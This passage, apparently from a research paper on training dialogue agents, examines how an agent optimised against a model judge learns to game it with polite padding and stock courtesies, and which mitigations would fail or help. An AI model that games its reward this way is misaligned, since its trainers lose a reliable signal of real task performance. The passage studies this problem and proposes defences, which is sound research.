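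Imitating earlier data has the same weakness when a language model wrote the data. Seeded iterated learning filters out oddities by keeping its lessons short, but the student would probably still learn to thank its partner in every turn, because that pattern is very regular. Lee and colleagues' fluency reward wouldn't help either, since stock courtesies are fluent.

Sarkar and colleagues brought in a partner that hadn't adapted to the agent, but this doesn't change what the judge overrates. Polite padding can also pass the utterance filter that Jiang and colleagues used.

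Human conversations would make a better reference than model-written ones. Researchers could train the starting model on them and set the KL penalty relative to that model, which would discourage the agent from returning to a wordy assistant's style. They would need enough conversations in which people handle the task well, because the penalty would also keep the agent close to the weak arguments and unnecessary concessions people make.
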